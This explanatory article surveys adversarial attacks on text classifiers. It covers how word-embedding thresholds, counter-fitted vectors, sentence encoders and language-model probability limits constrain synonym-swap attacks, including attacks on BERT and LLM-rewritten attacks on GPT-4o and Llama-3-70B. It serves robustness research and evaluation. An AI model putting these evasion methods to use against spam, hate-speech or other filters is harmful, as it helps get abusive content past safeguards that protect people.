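# Word-similarity and language-model limits on adversarial text attacks

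## What is an adversarial text, and why must an attack obey limits?

An adversarial text is a text that someone has altered so that a text classifier gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as a spam filter or a system that flags hate speech or decides whether a review is favourable. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such an alteration, and the classifier being attacked is called the target classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes these attacks as "evasion" because they change only the input to a classifier already in use, not its training. The idea predates today's neural networks. In 2004, two groups of researchers showed that adversarial texts could fool the simple linear classifiers in spam filters.

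*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example. The attack targeted a version of BERT, a neural network for language, adapted to classify film reviews. The model correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but classified it as positive when the attack changed "film" to "films". Making a noun plural is barely a synonym swap, and nobody would take the new sentence for praise. The new sentence is an adversarial example in the sense used here because the model misclassifies it although its correct label has not changed.

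### From images to text

The modern study of adversarial examples began with pictures. In the standard illustration, which Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, retell, someone adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda and an image classifier declares with high confidence that it is a gibbon. To a computer a picture is a long list of numbers, so the attacker can nudge every number slightly. A norm, which is a measure of the size of a list of numbers, says how large the nudges are overall. Common choices are the ordinary Euclidean length and the largest single change. The attacker then looks for an altered picture x′ such that

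f(x′) = y′ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original, f is the classifier, y′ is some wrong label and ε is a small number. If ε is small enough, people see no difference, and the correct answer cannot have changed.

Even for pictures the norm is an imperfect stand-in for the eye. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer and usually a large one by any of the usual norms. Still, a small norm does guarantee an invisible change, and text has no equivalent guarantee. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie". An attacker who nudges the numbers that represent a word inside a classifier will generally land on a point that belongs to no word, as Xu and colleagues note. And whatever the attacker does change, a reader can see. (There are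 exceptions. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, list attacks that insert invisible characters or exchange letters for look-alikes from other alphabets.)

So researchers had to replace "indistinguishable" with a weaker requirement. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to a software library for running such attacks, describes two alternatives. Some attacks are meant to produce a text that looks almost the same as the original, with a typo or two, though a spellchecker can undo many of these typos. Others are meant to produce a text with the same meaning, and limits based on word similarity and language models are used mainly in this second kind.

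A general form covers all of these cases. Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, ask for an x′ such that

f(x′) = y′ and c(x, x′) ≤ γ.

Here c compares the original with the altered version and may return several numbers, one for each property the attacker must preserve. γ is a matching list of thresholds, the values at which each limit starts to reject an alteration. If c is a norm and γ is ε, the formula reduces to the image definition. If the attacker accepts any wrong answer, f(x′) = y′ becomes f(x′) ≠ y, with y the correct label. For text, Kuleshov and colleagues put two measures into c, one for the difference in meaning and one for the difference in how probable the two texts are. They needed the second because they measured meaning by averaging the vectors of a text's words, and shuffling the words into nonsense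 doesn't change that average.

A text's allowed set contains every altered version of it that satisfies all the limits. An attack uses a search method to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. It succeeds on a text if the search finds a version in the allowed set that the classifier gets wrong.

### What the attacker sees and may change

The limits on alterations are one half of a threat model, which also states what the attacker can see. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the classifier's design but not its parameters.

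An attacker's options depend on what the model returns. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, a method for detecting altered texts, assume that the attacker receives a confidence score with every answer. This assumption is generous to the attacker, who can delete one word at a time and use the change in score to learn which words affect the answer most. Xu and colleagues point out that a more realistic black-box system may return only the label. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, give their attacker only the label and allow for an attacker who does not know which model the victim is running.

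Attacks differ in how freely they may change the input, and Gilmer and colleagues sorted the possible rules by what real attackers might want. Under the strictest rule, the attacker starts from a given input and may make only changes that nobody could detect. A looser rule permits visible changes as long as the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and viewers will put up with it. Other attackers may build an input from scratch, provided it looks genuine or carries some payload such as an advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition has no restriction at all. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to follow the strictest rule, but found no compelling example.

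A text attack must obey limits because an unrestricted attacker can change the correct answer along with the text. If the attacker replaces "great" with "terrible" in the review "The acting is great", the classifier switches from "positive" to "negative", and it is right to do so because the review is now negative. Xu and colleagues, using the words "amazing" and "awful", argue that the attack would be trivial if this counted as a success. A perfect classifier would also look completely defenceless, because it would change its answer every time. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, where they argue that an adversarial example loses its purpose if what they call the "should-be" output changes along with the classifier's answer.

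An attack has to preserve the correct label. Keeping the meaning is the usual way to do this, and it works for most tasks. Morris and colleagues imagine an exception, a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Xu and colleagues conclude that whether the label has stayed the same is inherently a human decision. But no human could make that decision at every step of an attack. One search method that Morris and colleagues tested queried the classifier more than 3,000 times per review on average, even though each review was a single sentence. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), human checks are inefficient and expensive, so researchers use proxies such as numerical limits.

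### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues describe four kinds of properties an attacker might have to preserve, and illustrate each with an example that fails to preserve it. They start from the opening line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Altered line that breaks it | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The meaning is different |
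| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The grammar is worse |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | A reader may suspect tampering, since Shakespeare never wrote "gonna" |

The kinds of limit are fairly independent. "Compares" is a mistake that leaves the meaning intact, while "winter's" is correct English. Non-suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that would pass in a kindergartner's homework could look odd in an academic paper.

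The word-similarity limit is a proxy for semantics. The language-model limit is a proxy mostly for grammaticality and partly for non-suspicion, on the assumption that text that reads oddly to people will also be improbable under the model. Neither limit directly checks the correct label or measures overlap with the original text, so attackers who care about overlap add a separate cap. Kuleshov and colleagues, for example, let their attack replace at most half the words.

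Researchers have been slow to agree on the right set of limits. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) still calls defining a valid threat model for text "a great challenge".

### The basic measures

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, that is, a list of numbers, so that words which people use alike lie close together. Real embeddings often have 300 numbers per word, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "film" is (3, 4), "movie" is (4, 3) and "banana" is (4, −3). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which one gets by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up and dividing by the product of their lengths. All three vectors have length 5. "Film" and "movie" score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and "film" and "banana" score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. A threshold of 0.9 would admit "movie" as a replacement for "film" and reject "banana". (To fit this into the general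 formula, let c be 1 minus the cosine, so that a smaller number means a closer word.)

Words that people use alike can have opposite meanings. "Fast" and "slow" appear in much the same sentences, and Roth and colleagues warn that ordinary embeddings can place such opposites near each other. "Summer" and "winter" carry the same risk. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart.

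A language model assigns a probability to a text, usually by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Suppose a model gives "Cats" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "chase" 0.1 after "Cats", and "mice" 0.2 after "Cats chase". The whole text then has probability 0.001. Longer texts have very small probabilities, so researchers use the natural logarithm, which here is −6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, and it is lower for more predictable text. In this example it is exp(6.9/3), or 10, which means the text was roughly as hard to predict as if there had been ten equally likely words at each step.

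If an attacker replaces "mice" with "rodents", and the model gives "rodents" a probability of only 0.025, the log-probability drops to −9.0 and the perplexity doubles to 20. Kuleshov and colleagues allowed a gap of up to 2 in log-probability on restaurant reviews and news articles. The gap here is about 2.1, so the swap would narrowly exceed their limit.

Two further measures of an attack are its success rate and the after-attack accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. The after-attack accuracy is the share of all inputs that the classifier still gets right once every successful alteration is in place. TextAttack's guide calculates both for an attack on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 of them wrong before the attack, which skipped those and succeeded on 128 of the other 157. The attack success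 rate was therefore 128/157, or 81.5%, and accuracy fell from 78.5% to 29/200, or 14.5%. After-attack accuracy also depends on how accurate the classifier was to begin with, so a poor classifier has a low after-attack accuracy even if the attack rarely works.

An attack's success rate means little unless its limits are also known. Looser limits allow more texts, which gives the attack more chances to find one that causes a model error, but the texts are worse. Roth and colleagues conclude that attacks cannot be ranked by success rate if they obey different limits. Authors therefore also report on the texts themselves. For example, *Q-FAKER* (2025) scores its adversarial examples by the cosine similarity of whole-sentence vectors, perplexity and the number of grammatical errors added.

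Attacks still use similarity thresholds, even on models newer than the classifiers on which the thresholds were first tried. Sultana and colleagues attacked two large language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Small unguided edits almost never worked, but rewrites by a language model, which had to pass a similarity threshold, often did.

### Attackers who need not look natural

Many real attackers do not care whether the altered text passes for ordinary writing, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. A spammer needs to get an advertisement past the filter, and Gilmer and colleagues count that as a constraint on the payload alone, with no original message to stay close to. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegal PDF, who know that someone has altered the file but do not care as long as it still says the same thing. Kuleshov and colleagues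 dropped the language-model limit for spam because the original emails were so often malformed that the model was no longer useful.

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) criticize the field, arguing that work presented as security research should start from attackers' actual goals. They offer a simple rule-based method that they consider closer to real practice. Their objection seems right for security, because a classifier could withstand every natural-looking synonym swap and still let through a crude message that a spammer would willingly send. The objection is weaker when the aim is to test whether a classifier classifies text as people do, because people must then be able to read the altered text easily.

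The limited evidence from real attacks favours Chen and colleagues. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector that identifies phishing pages from their images. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than with optimisation.

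## How does embedding distance decide which words may be swapped?

Many attacks use a word embedding to find candidate replacements for a word. They look up the vectors closest to the original word's vector and discard any beyond a distance threshold. This works only if words that are close in the embedding are also close in meaning, and in an ordinary embedding they often aren't.

### Why opposites end up as neighbours

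A program builds an ordinary embedding by recording which words occur near which others in a large collection of text. This method relies on the distributional hypothesis, which assumes that words with similar surroundings have similar or related meanings. But "expensive" and "inexpensive" also get very similar vectors, because either word can appear in a restaurant review with much the same text around it.

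*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of some example words in GloVe, a widely used embedding. The list for "expensive" includes "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the list for "east" begins with "west". An attack that drew on these lists could replace "expensive" with "inexpensive" and turn a complaint about prices into praise.

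Mrkšić and colleagues developed counter-fitting for dialogue systems that help people find restaurants, rather than for attacks. Such a system has to recognise that "pricey" means "expensive" without also accepting "cheaper". Counter-fitting adjusts an already trained embedding using lists of synonyms and antonyms.

### Counter-fitting

Counter-fitting measures the distance between two vectors as D = 1 − cos, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. It then searches for new vectors that minimise the sum of three costs. Writing D′ for the distance after the adjustment, the costs are:

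| Term | Cost | Summed over |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym repel | max(0, 1 − D′) | Listed antonym pairs |
| Synonym attract | D′ | Listed synonym pairs |
| Vector space preservation | max(0, D′ − D) | Pairs that were close to begin with |

Suppose a pair of antonyms starts with a cosine of 0.7. Its distance is 0.3, so it adds 0.7 to the total being minimized. It adds nothing once the two vectors are perpendicular, so pushing them further apart doesn't reduce the total. A pair of synonyms adds to the total until its vectors point in exactly the same direction.

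The third term keeps the procedure from badly distorting the rest of the embedding. It covers word pairs that were originally within a distance of 0.2 and penalises them only for moving apart. So when "expensive" moves, its old neighbours tend to move with it, even if they appear on neither list. Mrkšić and colleagues weighted the three terms equally, and a full run took less than two minutes on a laptop.

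Mrkšić and colleagues took synonym and antonym pairs from the Paraphrase Database, a large, automatically built collection of paraphrases. They treated pairs labelled "equivalent" as synonyms and pairs labelled "mutually exclusive" as antonyms. They took more antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database compiled by hand. This gave them 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Each synonym pair covers at most two words, so at least one word in six had no listed synonym.

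After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list for "east" no longer includes "west" and now has "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". The list for "British" is less impressive. It has "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain", which are related to "British", but few of them could replace it in a sentence.

Mrkšić and colleagues also tested the embeddings on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation with these ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, an embedding trained on paraphrases. Individual human raters reach 0.78 on average. In the original Paragram vectors, the similarity was far too high for "sunset" and "sunrise", "groom" and "bride", and "dinner" and "breakfast". Counter-fitting corrected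 the first pair but not the other two.

*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced Attract-Repel as a successor to counter-fitting, on the grounds that counter-fitting moves each listed pair without considering where the two words stand relative to all the others. Attacks have continued to use the older vectors, however. TextAttack's overview of published attacks includes one from 2021 that draws its candidates from a counter-fitted embedding.

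### The rule for single words

To find replacements for a word w, an attack usually takes the N words with the nearest vectors and drops any whose distance from w is greater than a threshold δ. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) sets N to 8 and δ to 0.5. In one example, a film review, this allowed the attack to make reasonable swaps, replacing "terrible" with "horrific", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters".

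The neighbour limit N and the distance threshold matter for different words. A common adjective may have dozens of near-synonyms, and N stops the attack from trying all of them. A rare or technical word may have no synonyms but still has eight nearest neighbours, which only the threshold can reject. Kuleshov and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, took the 15 nearest neighbours and set no threshold for individual words. Their attack changed "never before has an FBI director" to "never until has an FBI director". They attributed the error to the two words being unrelated and far apart in the embedding, which a threshold would catch.

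An attack must also choose which word to measure distance from. Alzantot and colleagues measured it from the word currently in the text, which might itself be a replacement. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, object that an attack can then replace the same word several times and drift away from the original meaning. They measured from the original word and allowed one replacement per position. Their rule is better if the threshold is meant to apply to the finished text, because under the other rule every step can pass while the total change is well over the limit.

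### Distances, squared distances and cosines

Some authors give the threshold as a maximum distance and others as a minimum cosine. For vectors of length 1, which is the usual format for counter-fitted embeddings, either can be converted into the other. Let u and w be two such vectors at an angle θ, and let d be the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them. Then

d² = (u − w)·(u − w) = u·u − 2u·w + w·w = 1 − 2cos θ + 1 = 2(1 − cos θ).

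A smaller distance always means a larger cosine, so both measures rank the neighbours in the same order. Morris and colleagues include this derivation because earlier papers treated the choice of measure as if it could matter. For example, Alzantot and colleagues also tried cosine and reported no noticeable improvement.

| Minimum cosine | Maximum squared distance | Maximum distance | Maximum angle |
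|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 60° |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 41° |
| 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 29° |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 26° |

The unit matters when someone reports a threshold as a bare number, such as the 0.5 used by Alzantot and colleagues. Their paper describes 0.5 as a Euclidean distance, which corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.875. Morris and colleagues give the same attack's threshold as a cosine of 0.75, which is right only if 0.5 is a squared distance.

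TextAttack's code uses the second reading. A comment in its version of the attack repeats the phrase "euclidean distance of 0.5", but the next lines assign the 0.5 to a setting named "max_mse_dist", where MSE would normally stand for mean squared error. The function for this setting subtracts one vector from the other, squares the entries and adds them up. This gives the squared Euclidean distance, because the function doesn't take a square root or divide by the number of entries to get a mean. A limit of 0.5 on the squared distance admits every word with a cosine of 0.75 or more.

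This does not prove that Alzantot and colleagues used a squared distance. Morris and Lifland worked on both TextAttack and the paper that gives 0.75, so the two sources are not independent. TextAttack's version of the attack has a limit of 0.75, and the original paper, read literally, describes a much stricter one.

TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), also has a word threshold of 0.5, but it is a minimum cosine. OpenAttack, another software toolkit, has a default threshold of 0.5 that is either a Euclidean distance or a cosine distance, depending on a setting. For unit vectors, "0.5" can therefore mean a minimum cosine of 0.875, 0.75 or 0.5. Two attacks that both use 0.5 could allow angles between word vectors of up to 29 degrees in one case and 60 in the other. Morris and colleagues later used human ratings to choose a minimum cosine of 0.9, which is stricter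 than all three.

The same threshold can allow different swaps in different embeddings, so the embedding is also worth checking. Mrkšić's code repository includes both GloVe and Paragram vectors as starting points for counter-fitting. Alzantot and colleagues write that they counter-fitted GloVe vectors. TextAttack has a function whose name also refers to counter-fitted GloVe vectors, but it loads a file called "paragram".

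### The rule for whole texts

A limit on each word does not limit the total change, because an attack could replace every word in a text with a slightly different one. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore required that the average of the text's word vectors, their measure of its meaning, move by less than 0.2.

If the attack replaces one of n words with another at distance d, the sum of the word vectors moves by d, so their average moves by d/n.

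Scaled to length 1, the previous section's toy vectors for "film", "movie" and "banana" are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). "Film" and "movie" are 0.28 apart, and "film" and "banana" are 1.41 apart. In a five-word review, changing "film" to "movie" moves the average by 0.28/5, or about 0.06, which is well within the limit. Changing "film" to "banana" moves it by 1.41/5, or 0.28, which is over the limit. In an eight-word review, the change to "banana" moves the average by only 0.18, which is within the limit.

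Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so the limit accepts any single replacement in a text of more than ten words. It can accept antonyms in even shorter texts. Counter-fitting aims to make antonyms perpendicular, which puts them 1.41 apart, so "terrible" could replace "great" in a review of eight words.

The effect of several swaps on the average word vector depends on their directions. Suppose an attack replaces 50 words in a 100-word text, the most that Kuleshov and colleagues allowed, and each swap moves a word's vector by a distance d. If all 50 changes point the same way, the average moves by 50d/100, so the limit of 0.2 holds d to a strict maximum of 0.4. If the changes are all perpendicular to one another, the average moves by √50 × d/100, or about 0.07d, which can never reach 0.2. Real changes will lie somewhere in between, but there is no obvious reason for the differences between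 fifty unrelated pairs of words to line up.

The limit on the average thus restricts little in long texts, where the main restriction is the rule that a replacement must be among the 15 nearest neighbours. The limit may have had even less effect in the original experiments. Kuleshov and colleagues write that each change must satisfy all their constraints, but the algorithm they print tests only the language-model limit inside its loop. TextAttack's version does enforce the 0.2 limit.

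### Word Mover's Distance and sentence encoders

Word Mover's Distance, an alternative to averaging, compares two texts by how far the words of one would have to move through the embedding to become the words of the other. Each word in a text of n words has a weight of 1/n. The measure finds the way to move all this weight from the first text's words to the second's that minimizes the sum of weight times distance over all moves.

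A single swap again gives a distance of d/n, so Word Mover's Distance is as lenient as the average towards one bad replacement in a long text. It is stricter about many replacements, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, while Word Mover's Distance adds up distances that are never negative. Fifty swaps at a distance of 0.7 in a 100-word text give a total of up to 0.35, whatever their directions. Like the average, however, Word Mover's Distance ignores word order, so changing "good film, bad sound" to "bad film, good sound" gives a distance of zero.

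A sentence encoder can detect that change. It is a neural network that processes a whole text, including word order, and returns one vector for it. An attack then requires the vectors of the original and altered texts to have a high enough cosine. TextFooler applies such a limit in addition to its word threshold, using the Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris and colleagues report that this encoder's scores correlate at 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity, compared with 0.865 for a version of BERT adapted to the task. Their own stricter attack uses a BERT encoder with a minimum cosine of 0.98.

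The encoder also takes more computation. An attack can calculate the distances between words once and store them, as TextAttack does, but it must run the encoder again on each new text. A correlation of 0.782 still allows considerable error, particularly because an attack tries many texts and keeps one that fools the classifier. TextFooler's limits, including the encoder, let it change "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" in a favourable film review. The classifier then labelled the review negative, which is a reasonable reading of the new phrase.

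### What distance misses

The embedding has one vector for all of a word's senses, and the attack looks up the word's neighbours without regard to the sentence, so it can choose a replacement that fits the wrong sense. "Jointed", for example, fits the sense of "articulated" in "articulated lorry". Kuleshov and colleagues found the same problem in news articles, where "ISIS claim responsibility for shooting" became "ISIS claim responsibility for filming", which matches the camera sense of "shooting". In another version of the headline, "claim" became "petition", which is close to the insurance sense of "claim".

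Their list of the nearest neighbours of "bad" mixes several senses of the word: "inclement", "mala", "naughty", "rotten" and "amiss". "Inclement" describes weather, "naughty" describes children, and "mala" is Spanish. Only "rotten" might safely replace "bad" in "the food was bad", and even that could change the complaint. Counter-fitting does not help, because its lists also don't distinguish between senses. Mrkšić and colleagues counted two words as antonyms if any sense of one was opposed to any sense of the other.

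Some of these errors also pass a language-model limit. Jia and colleagues printed randomly chosen examples from an attack that had to satisfy both limits. In one review the "worst" writing of the year became the "toughest", in another "badly written" became "desperately written", and a "beautiful" film became a "handsome" one. A reader can still guess which reviews are favourable, so the correct label is probably the same, but the meaning has changed and the wording is unnatural.

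Names and dates cause a different kind of error. In the articles that Kuleshov and colleagues altered, "Monday, March 16" became "Thursday, March 16", "FBI" became "Pentagon" in a reference to an assistant director, and "Trump" became "Obama" in a reference to Republicans backing him. Different weekdays appear in similar kinds of sentences, as do the names of different politicians, so an ordinary embedding places the words in each group close together. Counter-fitting separates two of these words only if its list of antonyms includes that pair.

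Kuleshov and colleagues suggest that factual errors may not matter in fake reviews or fake news, and that name-recognition software could prevent them. The first point is fair for reviews, because changing the day of a bad meal doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of it. It is less convincing for a classifier meant to separate real news from fake. If the attack replaces one politician's name with another in a true article, the article becomes false, and "fake" may now be the correct label.

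The most frequent errors are probably wrong inflections. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler or by the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and compared the results with those for the originals. Cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294. Wrong verb forms after words such as "can't" rose from 25 to 328, and wrong forms after "to", as in "want to knew", rose from 2 to 123.

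These errors follow from the original purpose of counter-fitted embeddings. The neighbours of "enjoy" include "enjoying" and "enjoys", which is useful for a dialogue system. Mrkšić and colleagues wanted their system to treat "moderate" and "moderately" as the same request. A program that only interprets sentences can ignore word endings, but an attack has to put the new word into a sentence, where the ending matters.

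A stricter threshold removes some bad replacements. In one review that Morris and colleagues quote, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while their stricter attack produced "clever traits". But a word's inflected forms can be among its closest neighbours, so they may be the last replacements to go as the threshold tightens. The change from "film" to "films" in the previous section came from the stricter attack, which has a minimum cosine of 0.9. Some attacks, including the 2021 attack in TextAttack's overview, also require a replacement to be the same part of speech. That would stop an attack from replacing an adjective with a verb, but it would still allow "film" to become "films", because both are nouns.

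## How does a language model limit what may be written?

The distance limits in the previous section take little account of how words fit together. The average word vector ignores word order, and a close synonym may still be wrong for its sentence. "Big" and "large" mean nearly the same thing, but people say "big brother", not "large brother". Alzantot and colleagues warn that an attack that swaps in nearby words without regard to syntax will produce sentences that look odd to a reader.

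A language model can help with both problems because the probability it gives a word depends on the words before it. "Brother" is likely after "my big" and unlikely after "my large". In a shuffled review, nearly every word is unlikely.

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, tried attacks with a meaning limit, a language-model limit, both or neither. With neither, an attack changed "i used to come here for happy hr" to "i traditions gs come here for happy hr". People judged the unrestricted texts poor. Adding either limit improved them considerably, though some kinds of error remained. The comparison gives no scores, so it doesn't show which limit helped more.

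### How one swap changes a text's probability

A text's log-probability is a sum with one term for each word. Replacing a word changes the term at that position and can change the terms for later words, but not those for earlier words.

Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 0.01 after "my", and "brother" 0.2 after "my big". It gives "large" 0.005 after "my", and "brother" only 0.001 after "my large". Replacing "big" with "large" halves the probability of the adjective and divides the probability of "brother" by 200, so the phrase becomes 400 times less probable. Its log-probability falls by ln 400, or about 6.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Most of this drop comes from "brother", which the attack did not change.

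The model determines how many later terms can change. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. In a trigram model, where n is 3, a swap affects only the terms for the new word and the next two words. If an attack changes "film" to "films" in "The film that my brother recommended was dull", a trigram model will miss the agreement error because "was" comes five words later. A grammar checker might catch it, and so might a neural language model, which can use a much longer context.

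### Four forms of the limit

Researchers have used these probabilities to set limits in four main ways. In the table, a token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Form | An alteration passes if | Published setting |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided bound | The log-probability changes by less than γ in either direction | γ = 2, for the whole text |
| One-sided bound | The log-probability falls by no more than δ | δ = 5, for a passage of up to 13 words |
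| Ranking | The new word is among the K candidates that fit the context best | K = 4, out of at most 8 |
| Ceiling | The perplexity of the new text is below a cut-off | 38,276, in every run of 8 tokens |

**The two-sided bound.** Kuleshov and colleagues introduced this form in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*. They required

−2 < log P(x′) − log P(x) < 2,

where x is the original text and x′ the altered one. Since e² is about 7.4, the altered text could be at most 7.4 times more probable than the original and at most 7.4 times less probable. They compared the two texts because they wanted an ungrammatical review to stay about as ungrammatical as it was.

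The upper bound is harder to justify than the lower one. It can reject a swap that corrects a mistake or replaces a rare word with a common one, yet readers are unlikely to suspect a text because it reads too well. The upper bound makes more sense if the attacker has to imitate a particular writer's style, including its mistakes.

The 2-nat limit allows a larger rise in perplexity for short texts than for long ones. Perplexity is exp(−log P / n) for a text of n words, so lowering log P by 2 nats multiplies perplexity by exp(2/n). This is a rise of about 22% for a 10-word text and about 1% for a 200-word text.

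A fixed limit on the total lets an attack swap a smaller share of the words as texts get longer. If every swap uses 0.5 nats of a 2-nat total, the attack reaches the limit after four swaps, which is 40% of the words in a 10-word text and 2% in a 200-word text. The limit on the average word vector has the opposite weakness, since it becomes looser as texts get longer. An attack that obeys both limits will tend to reach the word-vector limit in short texts and the language-model limit in long ones.

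This calculation leaves out swaps that make the text more probable. The bound applies only to the total change, so these swaps can offset others that make the text less probable. For example, an awkward word could lower the log-probability by 3 nats, and replacing a rare word elsewhere with a common one could raise it by 2. The total change of −1 nat would pass, even with the awkward word still in the text.

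Kuleshov and colleagues report that their attack typically replaced 10–30% of the words. In a 200-word text, even 10% is 20 swaps, so the limit allows an average net loss of less than 0.1 nats per swap. One altered restaurant review has "moved" for "went", "tastes" for "flavors", "dressings" for "sauces" and "friday" for "wednesday", among other changes. It seems unlikely that every one of these swaps lowered the log-probability so little. Gains from some swaps may have offset losses from others, or the program may have enforced the limit more loosely than the formula suggests.

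**The one-sided bound.** Jia and colleagues limited only the fall in probability. They took the word to be replaced together with up to six words on each side, and required

log P(altered passage) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5.

A threshold of 5 nats lets a replacement make the passage up to about 148 times less probable (e⁵ ≈ 148). "My large brother", with its loss of 6.0 nats, would narrowly fail. The 5-nat and 2-nat thresholds are not directly comparable, because they come from different language models and apply to different stretches of text.

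Jia and colleagues tested each replacement separately, with every other word as in the original, so they could list the permitted words for each position before the attack began. Alzantot and colleagues instead scored candidates in the current version of the text, which could already contain other swaps, so one swap could affect whether another was permitted.

Testing each swap separately does not limit the total loss. Suppose an attack makes 20 swaps in a 200-word review, far enough apart that their effects simply add up. The review could lose as much as 100 nats, which would raise its perplexity by 65%, compared with 1% under the 2-nat limit for whole texts. If the swaps are close together, no test covers the resulting combination of words.

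A loss of 5 nats also allows plain mistakes. One altered review that Jia and colleagues print has "I could n't wait unless this comes out on DVD", where the original had "I ca n't wait till". In the next sentence, "so many times" became "too many time".

Alzantot and colleagues rank candidates instead of setting a probability threshold. Their attack uses a language model to score, in context, the candidates that pass the distance threshold. It keeps the four best and chooses the one that most increases the classifier's score for the wrong label.

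This rule keeps the four candidates that the language model ranks highest, so at least one word passes whenever the distance threshold leaves any candidates. Suppose the candidates for "big" in "my big brother" are "large", "huge", "sizeable" and "bulky". None of them fits, but the rule keeps all four. It removes nothing when four or fewer candidates remain, which is often when the choice is worst. If there are eight candidates and all of them would read well, it discards four good ones.

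Ranking has a practical advantage because it doesn't require choosing a probability threshold for each language model. But it can only improve the average quality of the candidates, while a threshold can also rule out every replacement for a word.

Jia and colleagues describe the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues as using a threshold on the fall in log-likelihood. But Alzantot and colleagues describe only the ranking, and TextAttack's version of the attack also uses only the ranking.

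In *TextAttack*, the paper that introduced the library, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also ran Jia and colleagues' faster version of the attack. They expected it to succeed less often because its language model considers more context and compares each candidate with the original word. It succeeded on 73% of film reviews, while Alzantot and colleagues had reported 97% for the original attack. The drop fits their expectation, but they used a different classifier and only 100 reviews, so the language-model limit may account for only part of it.

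A ceiling on perplexity applies to the altered text alone, whereas the other three forms of limit compare candidates with the original text or with each other. The limit has to use perplexity rather than total probability because total probability shrinks as a text grows, so any fixed minimum would reject every text beyond some length.

A ceiling on how improbable a sentence may be is a poor test of grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) treat a sentence's probability as the result of both how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. A grammatical sentence can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message is unusual. The language model GPT-2, for instance, assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge",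 since people seldom write about more than one moon.

Hu and colleagues then pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets and tried to separate them by probability, using GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. No scoring method they tried exceeded 0.75, including average log-probability per token, which ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does.

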